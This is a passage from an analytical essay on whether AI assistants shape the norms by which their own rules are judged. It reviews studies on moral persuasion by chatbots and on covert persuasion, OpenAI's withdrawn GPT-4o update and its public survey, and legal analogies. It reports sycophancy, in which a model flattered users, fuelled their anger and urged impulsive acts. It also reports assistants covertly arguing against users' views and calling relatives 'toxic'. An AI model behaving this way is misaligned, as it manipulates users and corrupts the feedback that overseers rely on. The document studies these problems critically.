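Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, extended the search to news writing. For each language, he gave one of OpenAI's models the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences from news stories and compared its endings with the originals to find the words it overused. He then counted the 20 most overused words in news from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024. On average they became 15.1% more common, while a comparison set of words that the model did not overuse became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, by as much as 71% in German and 89% in Romanian, but less common in the other eight, including by 30% in Japanese. The lists also overlapped in meaning, with verbs for emphasising or highlighting something appearing in 24 of the 34 languages.

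Neither study shows that AI caused the change, as both say. Many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, perhaps through ordinary shifts in fashion, and nobody can observe the same years without chatbots. The mix of news sites in Juzek's collection varies from year to year. A journalist who publishes an AI draft also adds to the count without changing their own vocabulary. The podcasts mostly avoid that problem but cover a narrow group of speakers, and some words may have become more common because of the topics discussed. "Align" is an obvious candidate, since podcast guests had begun to talk about aligning AI with human values.

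Even if AI did cause these changes, they are changes in usage, and people can use a word more without thinking better of it. "Delve" may be an example. Its use in medical research abstracts fell from about 22 times per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025. Anderson and colleagues suggest that writers may have noticed the word creeping into their language, or that it had come to look like a mark of AI writing. If they are right, the norm moved away from AI's wording after usage had moved towards it. People could react the same way to an assistant that always agrees with them, but they would first have to notice the flattery, which is harder to spot than an unusual verb.

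### Moral judgements after a conversation

Two experiments from April 2026 come closer to the standards people use to judge rules. For the first, reported in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from the same OpenAI model. One reasoned like a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other like a utilitarian, who judges acts by whether they make people better off overall.

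Lyu and colleagues used 20 dilemmas about harmful acts to measure how far people lean each way. In ten of them, the harm leads to the better outcome, so the two ways of thinking conflict. In the other ten it does not, so both count against the act. Suppose someone rejects the act in a share *c* of the cases where both ways of thinking agree, and in a share *i* of the cases where they conflict. The method gives her a utilitarian score *U* and a deontological score *D*:

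*U* = *c* − *i*

*D* = *i* / (1 − *U*)

*U* measures how much a good outcome changes her answers. *D* measures how often she rejects harm when the outcome does not determine her answer. If she rejects nine of the ten harmful acts that do no good and six of the ten that do some good, *U* is 0.3 and *D* is about 0.86. She can score high on both, so she can become more utilitarian without becoming less of a deontologist.

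In the first of the two studies, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with one of the chatbots and judged it again, exchanging an average of about 49 messages over the session. In this second round, the group that talked to the deontological bot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on *D* than the group that talked to the utilitarian bot, and 0.98 lower on *U*. Two weeks later, when everyone judged the dilemmas alone again, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73.

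These effects are large for one session. They were measured on the same dilemmas that participants had discussed, so some participants may have remembered their conclusions about each case. Lyu and colleagues think this is unlikely after two weeks.

Their second study looked for effects on other opinions. The 274 American participants first judged the dilemmas, either alone or after discussing each one with one of the bots. They then considered 11 policies that the bots had not mentioned, including abortion rights, limits on gun ownership, compulsory organ donation and the death penalty. The deontological bot raised people's *D* scores, and this rise was associated with less support for ten of the policies and less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The effect did not favour the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry about breaking moral rules would rather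 leave things as they are than take part in a change that might be wrong. The utilitarian bot had no such effect, perhaps because people who care about outcomes still disagree about what the outcomes will be.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the dilemmas. It comes from a statistical estimate of how much influence passed through the moral scores, and something else that changed with those scores could explain part of that influence. Lyu and colleagues also measured policy views only once, right after the conversations.

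Nevertheless, the second study is relevant to how a chatbot might change the eligible set. In the quarrel example, one of the three people had a defeater against an assistant that took the user's side, because she thought, as a deontologist would, that it was wrong to condemn anyone unheard. In both studies the utilitarian bot made people care more about outcomes without making them significantly less deontological, so long use of such a bot might leave her defeater intact. In the second study, however, people who had talked to the deontological bot scored 0.75 standard deviations lower on *U* than people who had judged the dilemmas alone. If a chatbot can remove one consideration from a person's thinking while strengthening another, it can remove defeaters.

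The other April experiment tested whether a chatbot could push the same person in either direction. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with one chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and discussed non-moral matters with another. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above five and for strictness if they had rated it below five.

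| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts persisted for two weeks. Teng and colleagues describe them as growing stronger, but the changes between the last two columns were not statistically significant. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that people did not notice the attempt to influence them.

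The chatbot always argued for a milder rating, but people who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the next time anyway, so the chatbot may not have caused the change. This tendency would not be visible in the neutral row, which averages high and low ratings together. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this alternative explanation. But the sample was small and young, with an average age of about 23.

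### Persuasion in ordinary use

The participants in these experiments discussed moral questions because researchers had asked them to. Much of the evidence on political persuasion has the same limitation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Such experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation, but people who use an assistant for recipes and emails may never have one.

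Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied persuasion in everyday use. They built an assistant with web search, voice and the other usual features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. All participants had four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally and at most once per conversation. The other group used an ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

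| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income | 54 per conversation | 212 |

The covert effect was small and barely distinguishable from zero. On the question about $1,500 a month, the result was compatible with no effect.

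One reason was that the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had picked the topic because it is relevant to so many conversations about work and money, but after five weeks only a third of the group had heard anything about it. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never heard the argument.

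Even among people whom the covert argument reached, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, so the argument's rarity does not explain everything. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A passing remark seems to persuade people much less than a conversation about the subject. Its effect may also fade quickly. The estimate was 0.099 for people who had an opening in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 when Velez and colleagues counted openings in the whole week before it. But whether people had an opening depended on what they chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive.

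Users of the covert version were also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to make its assistant argue more often or more forcefully, and more users would probably notice. But the company could train persuasion into the model, while Velez and colleagues only changed the instructions. Their participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasion.

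### From persuasive bots to ordinary defaults

The bots in all these experiments were instructed to argue for something, but most defaults involve no such argument. An assistant that takes the user's side in a quarrel gives her one more experience of a confidant who does so, without arguing that good friends always do. She may or may not draw a conclusion from that experience. The closest evidence is still the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which an affirming AI that was not told to argue for anything left people slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions.

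Exposure also differs. Velez and colleagues paid their participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Relationship advice makes up under 1% of conversations with Claude, so an average user who had ten conversations a week would ask for it less than once in eight weeks. She would therefore encounter a default about quarrels even less often than the covert group encountered the argument about basic income. But when she did, the whole conversation would be about the quarrel, so it would resemble the open conversation more than the passing remark. People who bring every quarrel to an assistant would encounter the default more often than the average user.

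Large effects on a few people can shift average opinion as much as small effects on many. If a tenth of the population had a conversation that moved them by 21 points, the average would shift by about 2 points, twice the estimated effect of exposing everyone to eight weeks of covert persuasion.

How much such effects build up depends on how fast they fade. In an earlier part of their study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a more positive picture than others. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later, so the effect faded by about 16% a week. If every further conversation added another 0.168 and the total kept fading at the same rate, someone who had one such conversation every three months would never be more than about 0.19 standard deviations from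 where she started, but someone who had one every week would end up more than one standard deviation away. This is almost certainly too simple, because people are likely to learn less from the tenth conversation than from the first, and the weekly surveys in the covert part of the study showed no build-up at all. The calculation still shows why we can learn little about a default's cumulative effect from measuring one conversation unless we also measure how often people encounter the default and how much they forget in between.

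All of these measurements concern private attitudes rather than shared norms, and attitudes can change while norms stay the same. Each person in a group of friends might privately come to enjoy being told that she was right, yet keep presenting an absent friend's side of a dispute because she thinks the others would disapprove if she didn't. Teng and colleagues found tentative signs of such a gap. They also asked how severely the wrongdoers should be punished, which is closer to upholding a norm than a private rating of how immoral an act is. Those answers shifted modestly straight after the conversation, but the overall effect had disappeared two weeks later.

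Conversations with an assistant are also more private than a court ruling. People who see a ruling on the news know that millions of others have seen it too, so they can expect others to adjust. A user whose assistant has changed her mind about friendship doesn't know whether other people's assistants have changed theirs. That may slow the spread of a norm, but it could also hide a change until a poll or news story reveals that most people now think the same way. Jacobi and Jaeger's experiment suggests that people might then shift quickly.

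### Whether law is still a fair comparison

The view that AI rules and norms coevolve in the ordinary way relies heavily on the example of law. Research on privacy suggests that Dicey may have overestimated how much laws shape opinion, since a famous and unanimous ruling had no detectable effect on people's expectations of privacy after one year. But Dicey was writing about changes over decades, which a two-year survey cannot rule out.

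Law helps shape the public expectations that judges consult. If law moves norms only weakly, this circularity may have been harmless because most of those expectations came from elsewhere, so judges still learned something from them. AI would lack that protection if it moved norms strongly, and the long history of law and opinion shaping each other would then be no reassurance. If AI's effect on norms is also weak, the comparison with law holds, and the charge of self-certification is much weaker for now.

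When similar kinds of exposure are compared, the evidence so far does not show that AI shifts people's views more than a court ruling does. News of the *Riley* ruling raised expectations by 0.21 points, or very roughly 0.16 standard deviations judging by the margins of error that Kugler and Strahilevitz report, compared with 0.034 for eight weeks of covert AI persuasion. When Kugler and Strahilevitz told people about the ruling and immediately asked them again, the answers of those who had not already heard of it moved by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for an open conversation with an AI. However, answers to the legal question were easier to shift, because learning what the Supreme Court has decided is a good reason to change one's answer about what the police may do, whereas nothing a chatbot says about basic income settles whether someone should support it.

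AI does seem to differ from law in its reach. A week after *Riley*, most Americans in the survey had not heard of it, and the Court had no way to raise the matter with them when it became relevant to their lives. An assistant is available when someone is angry with a friend and wants to know what to think. Its effect on her may also last longer than a news story's, because she has taken part in the reasoning, but nobody knows yet whether it does. If Kugler and Strahilevitz had stopped after a week, they would have reported that rulings change expectations, and in the chatbot experiments by Lyu, Teng, Velez and their colleagues, the longest follow-up after a conversation was about three weeks.

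## Whether user approval is independent evidence for a rule

User approval can mislead a provider even if its assistant has not changed anyone's standards. If developers train a model to win approval, high ratings may show only that the training worked. OpenAI had this problem with the over-agreeable ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

The update was a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained it. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score each answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals can reflect whether answers are correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The model's behaviour depends on which signals the developer chooses and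 how much weight each gets.

For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Among other changes, it also altered how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release gave mixed results. Automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some staff who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour was slightly off, but their worries were mostly about tone and style, and they did not name sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

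OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user trial was a weak check because it partly repeated the training. OpenAI had just trained the model to get better thumbs ratings, and the trial measured those ratings, along with people's preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. A second check adds evidence only if it doesn't always make the same mistakes as the first. In the earlier example of the 200 rules, users approved 90 acceptable and 30 unacceptable ones, which left the provider 75% confident in any rule they approved.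 If a second check has the same error rates but its mistakes are unrelated to the users' mistakes, 81 acceptable and 9 unacceptable rules pass both checks, and confidence in those rules rises to 90%. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the users, the same 120 rules pass and confidence stays at 75%.

The testers were closer to an independent check because they judged the model by the Model Spec and their own sense of how it should behave, and the update had shaped neither. But they were not independent of OpenAI, and their verdict was vague enough to overrule.

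OpenAI noticed the fault only after release, from what it calls "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback". Users were also posting examples of the flattery online that weekend. User reactions had helped cause the fault, but they could also help expose it because someone who presses a thumbs-up button has usually seen one reply, addressed to her, whereas someone who reads a dozen strangers' screenshots can see that the model calls everybody's idea brilliant. Many users could also compare the update with the version they had used a week earlier, which someone whose first assistant was the over-agreeable one could not have done.

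In this incident, OpenAI gave people more of something they already liked. The update lasted only a few days, so it does not show that ChatGPT had changed what people want from a confidant. But such a change is harder to detect when people already like what they are given. If training favours whatever people enjoy, and using the product then strengthens their taste for it, ratings will rise for both reasons. A provider that looks only at ratings cannot tell the two effects apart.

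OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release when testers have serious doubts, even if trial users are happy. It also plans to let volunteers try some models early, but this will probably do less to make its evidence independent, because people who volunteer to test ChatGPT are likely to be among those it has influenced most.

### Approval of conversations that may disempower people

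OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how such conversations can go wrong and whether users like the ones that do. The study covered 1.5 million Claude conversations from about a week in December 2025.

They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or that her value judgements or actions do not reflect her own values. This is seldom visible in a transcript, so they looked for conversations with the *potential* to disempower, such as those where an assistant confirms a user's delusion or a user hands over her moral judgements or decisions. In one common pattern, similar to the quarrel example, users asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude labelled partners and relatives "toxic" or "narcissistic"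 and told users what to do about them. Users seldom pushed back.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). A Claude model rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so there could still be many errors about which cases were severe.

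Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a thumbs-up more often than average. This held whether the risk was to people's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and the pattern was similar across topics. Training a model on these ratings alone would reward it for such conversations.

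Developers usually put a preference model between raw ratings and training. It learns from human judgements which answers are better. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, they had Claude write up to 32 answers and let the preference model pick the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. So although users seem to prefer disempowering answers, the preference model neither favoured them nor selected against them.

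Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They think deference can be reasonable, as when patients defer to doctors. On this reading, a user who asks whether she was wrong to send the angry message may simply want somebody to tell her. If the assistant tells her, her thumbs-up is honest, and a critic who dismisses it is overriding her own view of what she needs.

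This reading seems plausible for some users, but it changes what their approval is evidence of. When a patient defers to her doctor because she cannot judge a treatment, doctors do not rely on her satisfaction to find out whether it works. Similarly, a user's thumbs-up for a verdict on her friend may be poor evidence that the verdict was fair, even if it is good evidence that she wanted one. A provider that accepted its users' desire to defer would therefore need *more* evidence from elsewhere, because it would be taking over a judgement that they had stopped making.

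Some users did regret deferring. They sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to write things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs that a user had acted against her own values got far fewer thumbs-ups than average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers identified these conversations partly by expressions of regret, and people who express regret naturally give low ratings. But users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, and most of them kept those beliefs.

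The study cannot show how the same person would have rated a different reply, and people who rate conversations may not be typical. It also does not show that Claude changed anyone's standards, since people may have liked being told they were right long before AI assistants existed.

### What OpenAI's public survey measured

A provider can get better evidence than thumbs ratings by asking people to compare several answers and give their reasons. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on which people might disagree about how an assistant should behave. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking.

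To find out what its own rules implied, OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same four answers according to the rules. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure measures agreement on which of two answers is better, guessing would have scored 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

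Earlier AI could have influenced this result at several stages.

| Stage | What OpenAI did | How AI could have affected the result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | Used AI-written prompts that covered principles in the Model Spec | Subjects that the rules overlook were less likely to come up |
| Writing answers | Had language models write the four answers | People could rank only the positions that the models had produced |
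| Recruiting people | Included people who used AI to different degrees | Regular users may have got used to how ChatGPT answers |
| Applying the rules | Had GPT-5 Thinking rank the answers | Its earlier training on human preferences may have pulled its rankings towards people's |
| Proposing changes | Had a model look for patterns in the disagreements, and separately had a researcher do so | The model could miss objections that a person would notice |

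OpenAI acknowledges several of these problems, including the ranker's training, and found an example of the last one. The researcher saw that participants wanted the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this.

Only the third row concerns a change in human norms. In the other rows, AI affects the measurement, which could produce agreement even among people who had never used a chatbot. People may also have influenced the rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people whose views had already led to some changes. Agreement is no cause for concern if it exists because a provider changed its rules to suit people, but the 80% figure would look the same if people had changed to suit the rules.

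Comparing participants who used AI a lot with those who hardly used it would help show whether using AI had influenced their answers. If daily users agreed with the rules 85% of the time and people who had never used AI agreed 70% of the time, the 15-point gap would suggest that it had, though people who like ChatGPT's style are also more likely to use it. If the two groups agreed equally often, personal use would be less likely to explain the 80%.

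The survey also has a limit unrelated to influence. A rule's eligibility depends on whether anyone has a defeater against it, and a ranking of four answers does not show this. A participant who ranks an answer last may still prefer a rule that produces it to having no settled rule, like the vegan who would rather eat at the steakhouse than miss the dinner. Another may rank an answer second and find both it and everything below it unacceptable. To find out, OpenAI would have had to ask people which answers they could accept.

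Its most useful evidence is probably the disagreement. Getting used to a rule is unlikely in itself to make people object to it, so their objections are stronger evidence than their approval. In the example of the 200 rules, once people had got used to most of them, disapproval changed the provider's confidence almost six times as much as approval did. The participants who wanted different behaviour on politics and sex were disagreeing with rules that ChatGPT had been following for some time.

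OpenAI adopted some of the changes participants wanted and not others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the results, lists among the adopted changes a clarification that the assistant may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic. The same wording appears in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec. Many participants also favoured political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting voters individually on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred. The October edition still barred it in most contexts, but Nolan's *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (2025) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that month that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults.

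OpenAI refused to allow tailored persuasion although participants approved of it, so it did not treat approval as enough. It had a good reason. Participants considered one prompt at a time, but much of the danger of targeted persuasion comes from an assistant doing it for millions of people. Still, a company that can overrule the public whenever it has a good reason should not present the rules it keeps as the public's choice.

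A second round followed in January 2026. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that the original participants had written or rated, such as whether an answer about universal basic income should give arguments on both sides. They then tested whether these criteria predicted which new answers people would prefer. The test used 140 of the original prompts, with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. A little over 60% of the time, people in both groups preferred the answer that scored better on the criteria.

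The new participants had not written the criteria, so the result did not depend on people agreeing with their own criteria. But a language model had written the new answers by revising the original favourites, and the new participants may have used chatbots as much as the returning ones. New participants can show that a finding holds beyond the first sample, but they are an independent check on an AI rule only if the rule has influenced them less than it influenced the first sample.

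The criteria are still useful because they record people's reasons. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion required the assistant to leave out moral and religious commentary, while another required it to include the Islamic context. A shorter version of the data keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it tends to reflect the dominant views. The full version is therefore the better place to start looking for defeaters, because it keeps the minority's reasons.

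### When a company's procedures count as proof

A survey can also mislead if regulators and the public treat its existence as proof that a provider's rules are acceptable. Something similar happened in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left unclear how employers had to comply. Companies wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up internal complaint procedures, and personnel managers promoted these as protection against lawsuits.

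The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that judges then came to accept such procedures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. She called this "legal endogeneity" because the organisations the law was supposed to regulate helped shape its meaning. She and her colleagues studied 1,024 federal civil rights opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred more to companies' procedures over time.

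Courts have sometimes examined whether the procedures worked in practice. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), a lifeguard sued the city because her supervisors had sexually harassed her. The Supreme Court held that an employer could in some cases defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help it offered. The city lost because it had never circulated its harassment policy to the lifeguards.

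That was a real test of whether the policy worked. The other half of the defence is more worrying, because an employee's silence can count against her. She may have kept quiet because she expected retaliation or had seen that complaints achieved nothing. A provider would make the same mistake if it treated a lack of complaints about its assistant as approval.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) describes a related pattern among technology companies, which write rules in legal language and offer appeals. Meta has set up a court-like Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they cannot justify a private company having so much power over public speech. Edelman's findings also raise doubts about whether the procedures improve decisions. A regulator who wanted to avoid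 the circle Edelman describes would ask how a survey changed the assistant's behaviour, and would not give the provider credit merely for holding one.

Abiri's own standard can be circular too. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, in which a power is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that its use is rightful. This is a reasonable way to study whether people will put up with AI systems. But if an assistant helps form that belief in the people who use it, legitimacy in this sense cannot also be an independent check on the assistant's rules.

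### Licences that create their own market

Under American copyright law, the practice of paying for licences can expand owners' rights without any court or legislature deciding that it should. The law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", and one of the four factors that courts weigh is whether the copying harms the potential market for the work. The legal scholar James Gibson argued in 2007 that cautious companies pay for licences they may not need, because the boundaries of fair use are unclear and the penalties for misjudging them are high. For example, a film producer might pay to show a poster in the background of a scene because the fee is small compared with the cost of a lawsuit. Once many producers pay, there is a market for such licences. If a producer then shows a poster without paying, a court may count the lost fee as harm to that market.

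AI providers could produce a similar circle among themselves. Suppose a large provider has its AI decline to judge quarrels by default, and smaller providers copy the rule because they fear criticism if they don't. The large provider can then defend its rule as standard practice in the industry, even if nobody at the smaller companies thinks declining is the best response.

Courts have tried in several ways to keep circular evidence out of fair use decisions. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a federal appeals court considered whether scientists at an oil company could photocopy journal articles for their files. Publishers had set up a clearing house that sold permission to copy. Texaco objected that the lost fees counted as harm only if the copying was unlawful, which was the question before the court. The majority replied that the reasoning would be circular only if the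 possibility of paying settled the case. It ruled against Texaco, counting lost fees as one consideration among several, and only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The dissenting judge, Dennis Jacobs, thought the reasoning was still circular, because a proper market would not form until courts had rejected the argument that such copying was fair.

The majority's limit does not fully answer Gibson, since cautious payments can turn an unlikely market into a traditional one. Later courts went further when the copying was "transformative", meaning it served a new purpose. In 2006 the same appeals court let a publisher print small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead, although the publisher had first tried to buy permission and had paid for other images. It held that a publisher's willingness to pay for some images did not prove that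 it had to pay.

*Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) applied this approach to AI. Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its language models on their books without permission. Judge Vince Chhabria found the training highly transformative and refused to count the fees Meta might have paid for it. No copier who relies on fair use has paid for that use, so counting such fees would make this factor favour the copyright owner every time. He cared more about whether Meta's models could flood the market with competing books and reduce the authors' sales. Meta won because the authors had offered little evidence of this, but the judge suggested that authors with better evidence would often win.

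Book sales are a better test than licence fees because they do not depend on what people think fair use requires. If sales fall because readers buy machine-written books instead, that is a harm however courts have ruled on licences. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent is an outcome of the kind Kazeev and Phan recommend, such as whether the friends made up.

The cases also suggest that a provider need not treat all approval alike. *Texaco* gave the suspect evidence limited weight, while *Kadrey* excluded it after deciding on other grounds that the use was transformative. A provider could first consider what a rule is about. If it concerns the length of answers, whether users like it is most of what matters, and it hardly matters that they have got used to it. Users' approval deserves much less weight when a rule concerns what an assistant tells people about absent friends, but excluding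 it altogether would go too far, because some of it may rest on experience.

### Where more independent evidence could come from

People who do not use assistants are the most obvious source of independent evidence. They could judge how an assistant handled a series of quarrels, without knowing whether a person or a machine had written the replies. If they disliked a default that users loved, the provider would have reason to investigate. But people who avoid AI differ from users in other ways and may dislike its style for reasons unrelated to the rule. They may also pick up users' expectations from talking to users and reading what they write. As assistants spread, non-users will become fewer and less typical.

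Judgements recorded before a release avoid some of these problems, because a later rule cannot change them. Old advice columns and internet forums already contain many verdicts on quarrels from before people had chatbots to consult. A provider could also ask a sample of people what a good confidant does, release a new default to some of them at random, and ask everyone again a year later. Suppose these percentages think that a good confidant takes the user's side:

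| | Before the release | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| People given the new default | 40% | 60% |
| People kept on the old default | 40% | 45% |

A provider that surveyed only the people with the new default would find 60% support. Support in that group rose 20 points, but the comparison shows that about 5 of those points would have come anyway and that the default probably produced the other 15. Those 15 points still have some value as evidence, since some people may have discovered that having someone on their side helped. But the provider could no longer cite them as independent evidence for the rule. The default's effect may also be larger than 15 points, because people in the two groups could influence each other.

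The old judgements would lose value with time, since people have good reasons to change their minds. They are most useful for showing that views have changed, and the provider can then ask people why. They are also only as independent as the people who gave them. Someone questioned in 2026 may have been using other assistants for three years, so those assistants might have influenced her answer even if the new default did not.

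Delayed ratings would address a different weakness, which is that people rate a reply before they know how things turn out. A provider could ask users a month after a quarrel whether they were glad of the advice. Some users' regret at sending Claude's messages suggests that this would catch some mistakes that a thumbs-up misses. It would be less likely to catch false beliefs that users had adopted and never discovered were false. A long delay also gives the assistant more time to change the standard by which the user judges its advice. A month may be enough to find out whether a friend has replied, but after five years of agreeable assistants, a user might approve of advice that she would once have regretted.

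All these methods leave out the friend who isn't in the conversation, who has the most reason to object when an assistant takes the user's side. If both people in a quarrel agreed to take part, a provider could show each of them the advice the other had received and ask whether it was fair. The people advised might then approve of a default of taking the user's side, while the people they had quarrelled with might object to it, which a thumbs-up button would not record.

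## Who controls the defaults

Language and customs change as many people try out variants, and nobody can set the outcome. But the company behind a popular assistant can change how it answers everyone who asks it about a quarrel, by retraining it or rewriting its standing instructions. ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026).

This contrast suggests that concentration could turn ordinary coevolution into self-certification. A speaker who dislikes a new usage still hears people who avoid it, so there are always some people whose standards it hasn't shaped. If one provider's default reached almost everyone, there might be no such people left, and the provider would be asking people whose standards it had shaped to judge its own rule. Whether this would happen depends on how much one provider can change people and on what other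 providers do.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a company can change the people who use its system. Their main example was a platform that recommends videos. Let *U* be the people concerned, *F* the set of actions the company could take, *z*(*u*) some fact about person *u* as things stand, and *z*_f(*u*) the same fact if the company took action *f*. The company's performative power is

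*P* = the largest value, over all *f* in *F*, of the average over *U* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))].

So *P* is the biggest average change the company could cause with a single action, whether or not it ever takes that action. The formula measures each person's change separately, so changes in opposite directions do not cancel out.

In the quarrel example, *F* could be the defaults a provider might choose, and *z*(*u*) could be *u*'s view of what a good confidant does, from 0 (puts the friend's case) to 1 (takes the user's side). Suppose a new default would shift the view of each of a provider's users by 0.15. If 1% of people use that provider, the average person's view shifts by 0.0015. If 56% use it, the average shift is 0.084, and if every provider made the same change, it would be 0.15.

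Because *P* is the largest possible effect, an experiment on any one action gives a lower bound for it. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used such an experiment to study Google without Google's help. Its browser extension randomly rearranged search results and collected about 57,000 searches from more than 80 people over five months. Moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. People's clicks therefore depended on the order of the results and not only on stable preferences.

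That is a great deal of power over clicks, but someone who clicks on a different link has not necessarily changed her mind about what she was looking for. An experiment on assistants would have to measure people's standards. The eight-week study of covert persuasion by Velez and colleagues comes close. It gives a lower bound near zero on an assistant's power over opinions about basic income, though a provider could do more than slip in an occasional remark.

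Norms also spread between people, which complicates the measurement. Hardt and colleagues' method for estimating performative power from existing data assumes that what a platform shows one person does not affect anyone else. If someone learns from an assistant to expect loyalty, and a friend who doesn't use the assistant picks up the idea from her, a comparison between users and non-users will understate the assistant's effect.

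### Competition and flattery

Hardt and colleagues also examined how competition affects performative power, using a model in which people change themselves to meet a company's requirements. For example, a video maker might make longer videos because the platform ranks them higher. If the platform is worth 10 to her and her best alternative is worth 7, she will give up at most 3 to adapt. A monopolist has the most power when people have no good alternative and it can tailor its requirements to each person. When two companies offer perfect substitutes, each company's power can fall to zero, because anyone facing a harsher requirement from one switches to the other. If competing companies collude, their power adds up to that of a monopolist.

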